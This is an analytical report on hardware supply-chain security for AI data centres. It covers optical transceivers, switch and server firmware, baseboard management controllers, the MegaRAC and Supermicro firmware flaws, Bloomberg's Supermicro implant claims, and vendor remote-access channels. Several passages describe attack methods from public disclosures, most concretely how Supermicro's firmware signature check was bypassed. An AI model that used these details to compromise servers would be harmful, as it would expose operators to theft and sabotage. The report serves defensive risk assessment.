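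Some optical modules for long links between data centres are about to take over encryption from the switch. Marvell's *MACsec for Scale-Across Networking* explains that the switch's forwarding chip has typically encrypted this traffic. Marvell is moving encryption into the module's signal processor, which costs less and makes upgrades easier. A module that encrypts traffic receives it unencrypted and has to hold the keys, so its owner must trust it much more than a module that only carries encrypted data. According to Cignal AI, non-Chinese companies, including Marvell, Ciena and Cisco's Acacia business, dominate the market for this type of module. Operators would therefore have to place this added trust mostly in Western suppliers, which matters more to a Chinese operator than to an American one.

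### Could a transceiver steal, infect or disrupt?

US officials fear that Beijing could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). The module's physical design makes some of these attacks much easier than others.

To steal data, a transceiver would need unencrypted traffic, a circuit that could pick out the useful packets, and a way to store them or send them on. A standard module has access to the traffic but lacks the rest, although its casing has room for more hardware. *Ghost in the ethernet optic* (benjojo, 2022) describes a one-gigabit module that the Russian company Plumspace sold for about $150. It contained a programmable chip and a Linux computer with 512 megabytes of working memory. The owner could set it to copy packets for chosen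 services to the internal computer, and a premium version could forward selected packets to a remote address. Plumspace openly advertised these capabilities and marketed the module as a "Smart SFP".

The computer inside that module handled about 125 megabits per second, an eighth of the link's speed. An encrypted tunnel that benjojo ran from it carried 10 megabits per second in one direction and less than 4 in the other. The module was much longer than a standard one, and its casing reached 55 to 60°C.

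A research prototype described in *FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) goes further by putting a programmable chip in a standard type of module normally used for 10-gigabit links. It was designed to add features such as firewalls to old switches without replacing them. The chip can filter packets or rewrite their addresses as they pass, and a program for translating addresses left more than four-fifths of its logic free. The paper also proposes versions that accept new programs over the network or generate their own traffic. A spy would want these abilities, but the prototype is far slower than an AI cluster's back-end fabric.

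Storage would be a severe limit at that speed. The prototype's programmable chip has 13.3 megabits of memory, enough to hold 1.3 milliseconds of traffic at 10 gigabits per second, or 17 microseconds at 800. A thief would therefore have to select packets and send them out immediately. The back-end fabric normally has no direct route to the internet, so the thief would also need another compromised machine to get the data out. The user-facing or management network may have such a route, and a stolen password takes up almost no capacity. Bulk theft of weights by a standard 800-gigabit module therefore looks implausible. A purpose-built module that steals a few valuable items over a slower link is feasible, but an inspector who opened it might well notice the extra hardware.

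Malware could reach the switch through the management interface. The switch's software reads data from the module, and a bug in that software might let a malicious reply take control of the switch. Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, argues that this would be extremely hard because the module would have to store the attack, deliver it through a narrow set of permitted commands and get past a signature check described in the management standard.

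That argument is strong against an outsider but weaker against the manufacturer, because a signature proves who signed the firmware, and a manufacturer that holds the key can sign whatever it likes. The argument also leaves out modules like Plumspace's, which can insert packets into network traffic and so attack machines on the network without using the management interface. The attack would still need a flaw or a weak password on the target machine.

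Disruption is the easiest of the three, because the microcontroller already controls the laser. Altered firmware could switch the laser off after a set number of operating hours. It could also raise the error rate slightly, making the link slow and unreliable in a way that would be hard to tell from ordinary wear. Neither attack requires reading traffic, and encryption would not prevent either.

Market concentration would increase the damage. One consultant told Schuman that Innolight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, reportedly supply most of the 800-gigabit modules in NVIDIA's AI clusters. The two independent sets of switches in NVIDIA's design offer little protection if the modules on both run the same faulty firmware. Buying the modules for each set from a different supplier would reduce this risk, provided the suppliers don't share firmware.

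### The dispute among specialists

Specialists disagree sharply about transceivers, partly because they have different modules in mind. Cignal AI sees "no bona fide security risk". It says that a transceiver, unlike the telecoms equipment that led Washington to restrict Huawei, has no management connection to the outside, and that the switch managing the module usually comes from a non-Chinese company. Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech told Schuman that the near-term espionage risk from Chinese modules now on sale is "thin". He thought security chiefs would do better to spend their money on software suppliers and protecting logins.

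Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, took the threat more seriously in the same article. She noted that modern modules often contain firmware, memory and a management interface, and warned of risks such as compromised updates, false diagnostic readings and delayed replacements during a political crisis. Irrational Analysis, by contrast, insulted Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies for taking the threat seriously. It claimed that machines encrypt all data before it reaches a transceiver, which is untrue of many back-end fabrics.

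A US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) order gave optical transceivers as an example of "logic-bearing hardware components", according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*. The description is accurate, but it is broad enough to cover every kind of module, whether it contains a microcontroller that regulates a laser or a computer that reads packets.

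Several participants in this dispute also have money at stake. The anonymous writer behind Irrational Analysis is heavily invested in semiconductor companies, and Cignal AI sells research on the optical market. The sceptics have the stronger argument about mass data theft through today's standard modules. Tsukerman's concern about firmware and disruption still stands, because most of their objections are about whether a module can read traffic.

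Nobody has publicly shown a malicious transceiver from a working data centre. *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban*, by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, notes that there is no confirmed public report of data access involving a Chinese transceiver supplier. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, complains that Washington has offered no evidence. The complaint is fair, but Beijing also offered no evidence for what it said about the H20.

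In a close laboratory parallel, *Reflecthernet* (2026) describes an implant that someone could hide in a copper Ethernet cable at the factory, during distribution or on a brief visit. The implant does nothing until an attacker directs a radio signal at it, and the reflection then reveals traffic in one direction. The method works on 100-megabit links, and extra hardware can force gigabit links down to that speed. These cables are common on management ports, while the back-end fabric uses much faster links.

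### What investigators have found in network equipment

Network equipment has a much longer public record than transceivers. In July 2020, the Finnish security company F-Secure published an analysis of two counterfeit Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches. The IT company that owned them had become suspicious in autumn 2019, when a software upgrade stopped them working. F-Secure found that the forgers had copied Cisco's design closely and added circuitry to bypass the check on the switches' start-up software. It found no backdoor and concluded that the forgers probably wanted only to make money.

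The case still shows that a customer can install and run a switch without noticing that its security check has been defeated. Someone with the same skills could have added a backdoor, and a more careful forger might have kept the upgrade working. Cisco had not made the switches, so the weakness in provenance lay with whoever sold them. In 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment from China and Hong Kong, some of which reached the US military.

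The unauthorised code that Juniper found in 2015 was a backdoor in a genuine American product. ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, encrypted private connections with keys that came partly from a random number generator called Dual EC. Whoever chooses the fixed number that this generator uses can keep a matching secret and use it to predict the output. Microsoft researchers had pointed out the danger in 2007, and documents that Snowden later leaked led many experts to conclude that the NSA had designed the generator to make such prediction possible.

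Juniper's version of the Dual EC random number generator used a different fixed number from the one in the US standard. In 2012, intruders replaced Juniper's number with another, which let anyone who knew the matching secret decrypt recorded traffic. In a later version of the software, the intruders added a master password disguised as ordinary debugging text. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues found in 2016 that an earlier programming error had disabled a second generator, which should have hidden Dual EC's output.

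Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the US Defense Department, a large customer, wanted it, and that investigators had linked the 2012 change to hackers working for the Chinese government. If both claims are correct, China exploited a weakness that had entered the product for the benefit of the United States.

An intruder can also alter firmware after delivery. Converge Digest's *FireEye Calls Out SYNful Knock* (2015) describes modified Cisco router firmware that gave intruders lasting access. FireEye confirmed it on routers in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India. The intruders appear to have installed it with stolen or default passwords, without help from Cisco.

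#### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. They judged it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The group got in through flaws in equipment such as firewalls from the American company Fortinet, then used stolen credentials and the administrators' own tools. It hid its traffic by passing it through hundreds of small-office routers, mostly old Cisco and NETGEAR models that no longer received security updates.

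Salt Typhoon, which the US government also attributes to the Chinese state, spied on telecoms companies. By December 2024, the White House had counted nine American victims. Cisco's researchers reported in February 2025 that the intruders had mostly logged in to its equipment with stolen credentials. They found evidence that a Cisco flaw had been exploited in only one case, and Cisco had fixed that flaw in 2018. Cisco had an interest in playing down flaws in its products, but agencies from 13 countries reported similar findings in a joint advisory in August 2025. They listed known flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies, and said they had not seen the group use any previously unknown flaws. Once inside, the intruders used the routers' built-in functions to copy traffic, so they did not need a spying device in the hardware.

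The FCC treats the same attacks as evidence against foreign-made routers. It said such routers were involved in Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and the operations of another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, according to Network World's *FCC bans foreign routers, putting enterprise network risk in focus* (2026). These could include routers from American brands, which make most of their small routers in Asia. But the attackers used old flaws and stolen passwords, and routers made in the United States with the same firmware would have had the same flaws.

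China denies responsibility for Volt Typhoon, and one of its state cybersecurity agencies has called the case an American fabrication. China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into China's National Time Service Center by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand of phone and then using stolen login details. No outside source has confirmed this account, but the method it describes is much the same as the one attributed to Volt Typhoon.

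There is firmer evidence that American attackers also exploit equipment regardless of its origin. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the NSA. The tools worked against firewalls from two American companies, Cisco and Fortinet, and a Chinese one, Topsec. According to documents Snowden leaked, the NSA had also broken into Huawei's own servers, partly to learn how to spy on the company's customers.

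### How much weight origin deserves

In this record, the maker's nationality is a poor predictor of which equipment attackers compromise. Attackers chose products that their targets used and that had an exploitable flaw, had an old password or no longer received updates. An operator with a limited budget should therefore fix known flaws, replace unsupported equipment and protect administrators' logins before replacing sound equipment because of its origin.

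Critics of the FCC's restrictions on consumer routers make a similar case. The Internet Governance Project's *Fake Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a ban based entirely on foreign origin does nothing for security, and Security Point Break (2026) reports calls for firmware audits and proof of patching instead. These measures would have addressed more of the weaknesses that Volt Typhoon used than a ban would have, though an audit may not find a well-hidden backdoor.

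People who put more weight on origin reply that the record of known attacks is biased because it leaves out any backdoor that has stayed hidden. Juniper's altered code went unnoticed for about three years, and Crypto AG's rigged machines stayed in use for decades. British reviewers studied Huawei's code for years and found serious flaws, which they did not attribute to the Chinese state, but even a long review can't prove that the code contains no backdoor.

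The lack of a discovered backdoor is stronger evidence of safety if researchers would probably have found one. Suppose a buyer starts with a 10% suspicion that a product contains a backdoor. If researchers would have had a 50% chance of finding it by now, the lack of any discovery lowers the suspicion to about 5%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, it falls only to about 9.5%. The lack of discoveries is therefore fairly reassuring about a feature in every unit of a popular product that many people examine, but it offers very little reassurance about one altered shipment or a chip that nobody has taken apart. Few independent researchers appear to have studied the firmware of 800-gigabit transceivers, so the lack of discoveries is weaker evidence of safety for them than for a widely studied router.

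The same reasoning applies to American equipment, so hidden backdoors are not in themselves an argument against any particular country. The case for treating suppliers differently must rest on what their governments can make them do and what those governments want. If the American account of Volt Typhoon is right, China has prepared to disrupt foreign infrastructure, which makes sabotage through a supplier more believable. However, Volt Typhoon found an easier way in than through a supplier. As operators close the easier routes, tampering with a supplier's products may become more attractive, and the past record will be a weaker guide to the risk.

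Origin matters more for switches than for standard transceivers, because a switch maker can keep changing the code that inspects and redirects traffic, often through updates that customers install routinely. A transceiver maker can do far less, and the most credible threat from it is a fault that stops many links at once. Buyers worried about spying should first check who writes and signs the switch's software. Those worried about sabotage should also check how many of their links depend on a single module maker.

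## Server firmware and management controllers

Switches and transceivers carry data between machines, while a server's firmware controls the machine that processes the data. An attacker who can alter that firmware therefore does not need to intercept data in transit. The two most powerful kinds are the start-up firmware and the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC). Both often come from a company whose name does not appear on the server.

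### How a server starts

In a typical server, the BMC starts on standby power as soon as someone plugs the server in, while the main processor is still off. It loads its own operating system, usually a version of Linux, from a flash memory chip on the board, and administrators can then log in to the BMC.

When the server powers on, a small security processor that Intel and AMD supply with their chips usually runs before the main processor. It starts from code that nobody can change after manufacture. The main processor then runs the UEFI firmware, the modern replacement for the BIOS, from another flash chip. This firmware sets up the memory and finds the drives, network cards and AI chips, which run their own firmware.

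The UEFI firmware next looks for an operating system on a drive or over the network. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware checks the signature on the first part of the operating system before running it. The operating system loads its drivers and then the security software. Each piece of code can alter the ones that start after it, including the security software, which starts near the end. On Intel and AMD servers, some UEFI code also keeps running in system management mode, a processor mode whose memory the operating system can't read.

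### What a BMC can do

The most common baseboard management controller (BMC) chips come from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. Its AST2600 has two modest processor cores and its own memory and network connection. An administrator can use the BMC to turn the server on and off, see its screen, type on its keyboard, and start it from a disk image attached over the network. Someone who controls the BMC therefore has about as much power over the server as someone standing at it with a keyboard and a USB stick.

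Some BMCs can also give an attacker access to the server's main memory. In 2018, the French researchers Fabien Périgaud, Alexandre Gazet and Joffrey Czarny took over iLO 4, the BMC in many HPE servers, and used it to read and change that memory while the server was running. Model weights usually pass through main memory on their way to the AI chips.

In addition to its main management controller (the BMC), an AI server may have another on the board that carries the AI chips. In early 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its eight-chip Hopper boards that let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the board's controller, so an intruder with control of the BMC could also take over the controller that manages the AI chips.

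### Why reinstalling the operating system doesn't help

Firmware survives a reinstallation because it is stored on separate flash chips, and the reinstallation rewrites only the server's drives. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes a 2019 experiment in which the American firmware-security company rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, IBM had deleted an extra user account but the altered firmware was still there. A malicious customer could have left harmful firmware for the next customer. IBM responded by reinstalling BMC firmware between customers.

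Ordinary security software runs on the main processor and can't read the memory of the baseboard management controller (BMC). It can query the BMC for the installed firmware version, but altered firmware can report a false one.

Attackers have installed malicious firmware on servers' management controllers outside the laboratory. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant it had found in the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) of HPE servers. The implant repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded, so an administrator who tried to remove it with an update would have thought it was gone.

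A compromised BMC's traffic still crosses the management network, where separate equipment can record it. An implant that contacts an unfamiliar address may stand out in those records even if nothing on the server reveals it. Eclypsium, which sells tools for checking firmware, therefore overstates the problem when it calls network monitoring "blind" to a compromised BMC.

### The MegaRAC login flaw

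MegaRAC is BMC software from AMI, an American company that sells firmware to server makers. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that let an attacker become an administrator without a password.

MegaRAC could accept requests without a password from the server that the BMC managed. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, it recognised those requests by an address that a sender could forge, so an outsider could pose as the server. Eclypsium used this flaw to create an administrator account on HPE's Cray XD670, a system for AI and scientific computing. It also confirmed the flaw in emulated firmware from an Asus server and found it in an ASRock Rack device by examining the code.

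An intruder with such an account could install malware, replace firmware or make the server restart endlessly. Eclypsium warned that the intruder might also damage parts by raising their voltage, or send the same commands to every BMC on the management network, though it did not demonstrate an attack on multiple BMCs. It gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 for BMCs exposed to the internet, and 9.4 on the newest version of the scale for BMCs reachable only from a nearby network. A search found roughly 1,000 exposed systems that might be vulnerable.

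The flaw closely resembled one that Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023. AMI had fixed the earlier flaw, but the researchers could not tell whether that fix was incomplete or a later change elsewhere had introduced the new one.

AMI could not repair the servers directly, so each manufacturer had to add AMI's fix to its own firmware, and each operator then had to take servers out of service to install it. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reports that HPE released its update in March and Lenovo on 17 April, while Asus released updates for four motherboards only around June. The American storage company NetApp also had affected products.

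On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a deadline of 16 July for federal civilian agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product. The flaw was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium, which as of March knew of no attacks using it. CISA cited evidence of active exploitation but did not name the attackers or victims, so the entry does not establish whether any AI data centre was among the targets.

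### What Supermicro's signature check missed

Supermicro is an American company that makes many of the servers in AI data centres. Its baseboard management controllers (BMCs) check for Supermicro's signature before installing new firmware, but researchers got past the check three times in about a year.

The check worked in three steps, as Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, explains for the firmware-security company Binarly. The BMC read a table in the uploaded file that listed the signed regions, such as the boot loader and the operating system's core. It joined the contents of those regions and calculated a hash, a short number that changes if the contents change. It then used a stored public key to verify that Supermicro had signed that hash:

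hash = SHA-512(region 1 ‖ region 2 ‖ … ‖ region *n*)

The BMC read the table from the same file it was supposed to be checking. An attacker could therefore move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, change the table to point there and put malicious code in the original place. The BMC would calculate the hash from the genuine code, find that the signature matched and install the whole file. When it next started, it would run the malicious code.

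NVIDIA's security researchers found the first version of this flaw, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. Supermicro's fix restricted the positions and names the table could contain. Binarly then found a new flaw (CVE-2025-7937): a forged table placed ahead of the real one could still satisfy those rules.

Binarly found a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, on a newer motherboard that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust. The board's protected start-up code worked as built, but it checked only the BMC's boot loader, not the operating system core that the boot loader started. When Binarly modified the core, the BMC still ran it.

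An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC to use either flaw, which is why their severity scores are moderate, at 6.6 and 6.4 (The Hacker News, 2025). A stolen password or a login bypass like the one in MegaRAC would provide that access. The scores understate what an intruder gains, since the flaws let temporary access persist even after the operator changes every password. For CVE-2025-6198, CISA's assessment in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) recorded no exploitation but a "total" technical impact.

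Supermicro's September 2025 fixes failed too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly bypassed both by splitting or relabelling regions in the table. The January 2026 versions specified the two locations where the important data could be and required the BMC to read the signed table. Ivanov confirmed that these fixes worked and that an attacker could no longer install an older, vulnerable version.

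Two weaknesses remained. Supermicro had not replaced its signing keys, and on the newer motherboard the added checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control might be able to switch them off. Nothing in this history suggests that Supermicro left the vulnerabilities in on purpose, and a company protecting a backdoor would probably not have wanted outside researchers examining the same few functions for a year.

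### Flaws found in 2026

Most manufacturers build their start-up (UEFI) firmware on EDK II, which is open-source code. On 22 October 2026, the project that maintains EDK II disclosed CVE-2026-97631, an error dating from 2008 in the code that lets a server load its operating system over the network. AI models at Google and Anthropic found the error independently, in May and September, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

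To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs no password but must be able to send traffic to the server during the short time it is booting over the network. The attacker sends oversized error messages that overflow a fixed-size area of memory. This reliably crashes the boot process, and an attacker who knows the exact firmware version can run code before the operating system loads. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. Data centres often boot servers over the network to install many at once, so reinstalling a server to clean it can expose it to this flaw.

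The discoverers had planned to keep the flaw quiet until January 2027. According to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), AMI revealed it early by publicly posting a fix in September. By 2 December, HPE had released fixed firmware for many servers, but Supermicro offered it for many older boards only on request. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) found no reports of attacks, although exploit code was already public. It cites Anthropic's estimate that critical UEFI fixes take six to twelve months or more to reach machines in use.

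In August, HD Moore of the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from American and Chinese brands, including HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo and Huawei. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that Moore had found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, 54% of them with at least one of these flaws. A survey of more than 120,000 BMCs inside company networks found critical flaws in 29%. The 29% figure is more relevant to AI data centres, because their operators should not be exposing BMCs to the internet, though the survey covered companies of many kinds.

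Open code did not prevent such errors. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical login-bypass flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to MegaRAC that NVIDIA uses in some of its newest AI systems. Publishing code does not ensure that anyone reviews it. For example, the part of EDK II that contained the 2008 error had been without an assigned maintainer since mid-2023.

Large buyers have started to look for firmware flaws themselves. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, found a BMC flaw that Supermicro disclosed in June. An administrator could use the flaw to run unauthorised commands and permanently compromise the controller. Few customers have CoreWeave's staff or purchasing power, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers of AI hardware have little leverage because so few companies sell it.

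### One supplier, many brands

Competing manufacturers, including American and Chinese companies, use AMI's MegaRAC firmware. GIXtools lists NVIDIA, AMD, Supermicro, Fujitsu and Huawei among its users. Dell, HPE and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Inspur have used it too. They don't all use it in every product, and each may modify it, but a flaw in the shared code can affect all of them.

An American operator who replaces a Huawei server with a Dell because Huawei is Chinese may therefore get BMC code from the same supplier, and a Chinese operator who buys from Inspur to avoid American technology may still be running AMI's code. The server brand's nationality does not show who wrote the code or which company has to fix it. MegaRAC itself is only roughly American, since AMI also employs developers in India and Taiwan.

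AMI in turn uses other people's code. In 2018, the volunteers who maintain lighttpd, a small open-source web server, fixed a memory flaw without announcing it as a security problem. AMI, which used lighttpd in MegaRAC, missed the fix. Binarly reported in April 2024 that Intel and Lenovo had sold servers with the flaw for years as a result. To find the source of the flaw, a buyer would have had to trace the BMC code past AMI to lighttpd.

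In October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group, called for a security review of Intel's products. It cited flaws in BMCs and claimed that Intel used remote management as a cover for monitoring users. The flaws were real, but the association published no evidence that Intel had planted them or spied through them. American critics of Chinese equipment often make the same kind of argument, alleging a backdoor when they have shown only vulnerabilities.

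Because several server brands share AMI's firmware code, an attacker who altered it before it reached the server makers could also compromise those brands at once, much as the altered SolarWinds update compromised many of that company's customers. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to AMI. Server makers produce and sign their own versions of the firmware, which gives them a chance to notice a change, but they would have to examine AMI's code, which they buy partly to save themselves the work of writing it.

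### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

The best-known allegation of server tampering concerns Supermicro. On 4 October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards at subcontractors' factories in China. The chips supposedly worked through the baseboard management controller (BMC), contacted outside computers and prepared the server to accept further code. The article said that Apple and Amazon had found the chips in 2015 and that the operation had affected almost 30 companies. It relied on 17 unnamed sources for the tampering and other parts of the account.

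The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server and was under no secrecy order. It suggested that the reporters had confused their story with an infected driver it had found on one Supermicro server in 2016. Amazon said it had found no modified hardware in Supermicro boards, and Supermicro said no customer or government agency had told it of any. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Bloomberg to retract the story, but Bloomberg never has.

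The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, asked anyone with first-hand evidence to come forward and worried that people were "chasing shadows". Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few experts named in the article, said he had explained to the reporters how such implants could work in theory and was uneasy that the story matched his explanation so closely.

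In December 2018, Supermicro told customers that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its motherboards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. The test is evidence against widespread tampering, but it could easily have missed a few boards altered for particular customers.

Robertson and Riley returned to the subject in February 2021 with *The Long Hack*, which made broader claims and drew on interviews with more than 50 people. They reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of servers sending information about its networks to China because of code hidden in their start-up chips. They also reported that Chinese hackers had entered Intel's network in 2014 through an update from Supermicro's website, and that in 2015 the FBI had warned companies about added chips. Supermicro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations.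 The NSA said it could not confirm the Pentagon incident. Intel acknowledged an attack but said it had caught it early and lost no data.

#### Could such an implant work?

Researchers soon showed that such hardware implants could work. In December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated a device that sat between a Supermicro board's BMC and its flash chip and changed the firmware as the BMC read it. The firmware stored on the flash chip stayed the same, so an inspector who copied it from there would have found nothing wrong. In 2019, Monta Elkins used equipment costing less than $200 to solder a $2 chip onto a Cisco firewall, where it changed the settings at start-up to let an outsider in.

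The US National Security Agency (NSA) had worked on similar methods years earlier. A leaked NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 listed implants for the start-up firmware of Dell and HP servers, one of which used added hardware with a radio link. The catalogue is stronger evidence that a state developed such tools than any public evidence about Supermicro, although it does not show how often the NSA used them.

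#### Why no specimen has appeared

Neither Bloomberg article came with a board, chip or firmware file that independent researchers could examine, and none has surfaced since. If almost 30 companies had received altered boards, at least one board would probably have reached a researcher, a court or a second-hand dealer by now. Investigators may have seized the boards and kept them secret, but that is less plausible for dozens of victims than for a few altered boards, and it does not fit easily with Apple's statement that it was free to speak.

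The claim about Apple and Amazon therefore looks weak. The 2021 claim that Intel received malware from a compromised update site has better support, since Intel confirmed that an attack took place, and attackers used the same route against ASUS's customers in 2018. This kind of attack requires neither a hidden chip nor help from a factory.

Tampering with firmware would also have been easier for a spy than adding hardware. In September 2018, a month before *The Big Hack*, Eclypsium reported that the BMCs on several generations of Supermicro boards installed new firmware without checking its signature. Someone at a factory, warehouse or repair depot could have replaced the firmware without leaving an extra part for an inspector to find.

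## Remote diagnostic and support tools

If a vendor can reach a server over a network, someone who wants to replace the server's firmware doesn't have to get into a factory or repair depot. Vendors often have this access because customers want quick repairs and the manufacturer's engineers may know more about a failing switch or chiller than anyone on site. It takes five main forms, and many products combine several.

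| Form | What leaves the site | What can come in | Who holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Serial numbers, software versions, temperatures, error logs | Normally only a confirmation of receipt | The device or a program on it, using a key from the vendor |
| Remote login | Anything the engineer can see or copy | Commands, files and firmware | The vendor's engineers, unless the operator issues the accounts |
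| Automatic updates | Model, version and network address | New code | The vendor, which holds the signing key and runs the update server |
| Cloud-run management software | Settings, logs and status | Any command the software offers | The operator's administrators and some of the vendor's staff |
| Separate cellular modem | Anything the attached equipment can send | Anything that equipment accepts | Whoever controls the modem and its SIM card |

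### Switches and servers

Telemetry lets a vendor spot a failing fan or drive and send a replacement before the part stops working. Routine readings are of limited use to a spy, but after a crash engineers may ask for larger diagnostic files, which can contain passwords or data from the machine's memory. In autumn 2023, intruders got into the support system of Okta, an American company that manages logins, and took files that customers had uploaded for troubleshooting. Some files contained session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. The intruders used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

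If the readings don't explain a fault, a support engineer may log in to the switch or to the server's BMC, where flaws like MegaRAC's add to the risk. An intruder with the login that the engineer uses to repair a configuration could also copy traffic or create a hidden account. In December 2024, BeyondTrust, an American remote-support software company, told the US Treasury that an intruder had obtained a key to BeyondTrust's cloud service. The intruder had used the key to get into Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state.

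Automatic updates send out very little information, but they bring in code that runs with high privileges. The malicious ASUS update spread this way as quickly as repairs do. Large operators therefore tend to turn off automatic updates for switches and servers and install new versions on their own schedule.

With cloud-run management, operators control their devices through the vendor's website instead of a management server on their own site. Each device opens a connection to the vendor's service and keeps it open, so commands can arrive even if the firewall blocks all incoming connections. Cisco's Intersight, for example, lets administrators restart servers and install firmware from a browser. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could do the same to all of that operator's connected servers, and one who took over the service itself might reach many operators.

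Operators sometimes attach a cellular modem to their own switches so that they can still log in when a bad configuration has cut off the main network. The modem's connection bypasses the site's network, so an intruder who gets into the modem avoids the firewall and any monitoring on that network.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is NVIDIA software that combines telemetry with a cloud-run dashboard. NVIDIA introduced it as opt-in but now requires some customers outside the United States to run it. An open-source program on each server, called the agent, sends data to a service that NVIDIA operates. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it can't change the server's settings. Operators can save a sample of its output locally to see what it collects.

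NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each item the agent collects. The agent reports every server's name, private and public network addresses, and operating system and driver versions, along with each AI chip's serial number and firmware version. It also continuously sends temperatures, clock speeds, memory use and errors. The list does not include prompts, training data or model weights.

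An outsider could still use this data to get a rough location from the public address, guess from memory use when a large training run is under way, and see from the version numbers which machines may have known flaws.

An update could also give a read-only agent new powers, so a cautious operator would check each new version against the published code.

The service can also check a chip's firmware. The chip signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA compares them with the values it recorded when it built the firmware. The check runs daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation. It could detect a reseller's changes to the firmware, but not a function that NVIDIA had put there, because NVIDIA supplies both the firmware and the expected values. A pass would therefore not resolve Chinese suspicions of a remote shutdown function.

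### Power, cooling and building controls

Vendors use the same kinds of access for a data centre's power and cooling equipment. TIA's *Securing Converged Data Center Infrastructure Through Supply Chain Trust* describes how central management software now links power distribution, cooling, environmental sensors and door-access systems, so a compromise in one can spread to others. The power draw and cooling load readings that leave the site show when the AI chips are busy, though they may look harmless. Incoming commands can do more damage because they can open a breaker, stop a pump or raise a temperature limit, much as the attackers did to French supermarkets' refrigerators.

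Credentials for facility equipment are often spread among more parties than those for servers. The manufacturer, the installer and a local maintenance contractor may each have a login, and few operators employ enough specialists to do without these firms. Backup generators often have a cellular modem so that a service company can check fuel levels and faults even when the site's own network has lost power.

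In 2022, the security company Armis disclosed three serious flaws in Smart-UPS backup power units from APC, a brand of the French company Schneider Electric. Two were in the encrypted connection between the units and Schneider's cloud service, and the third let the units accept unsigned firmware. Armis showed that an attacker could take over a unit over the internet and make one of its capacitors overheat and burst. These models mostly protect offices and small server rooms, but larger power systems can also connect to the cloud.

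WilmerHale advises companies planning a data centre to identify which systems could communicate with the outside, through which channels and with whom. Companies can easily miss channels that the vendor never documented, and three disputes over Chinese-made equipment concern such channels.

### Communication devices in solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* (May 2025) reports that manufacturers build inverters to allow remote access for updates and maintenance, and that utilities usually install firewalls to stop them communicating directly with China. Two unnamed people told Reuters that unexplained communication devices had been found in Chinese inverters and could bypass these firewalls.

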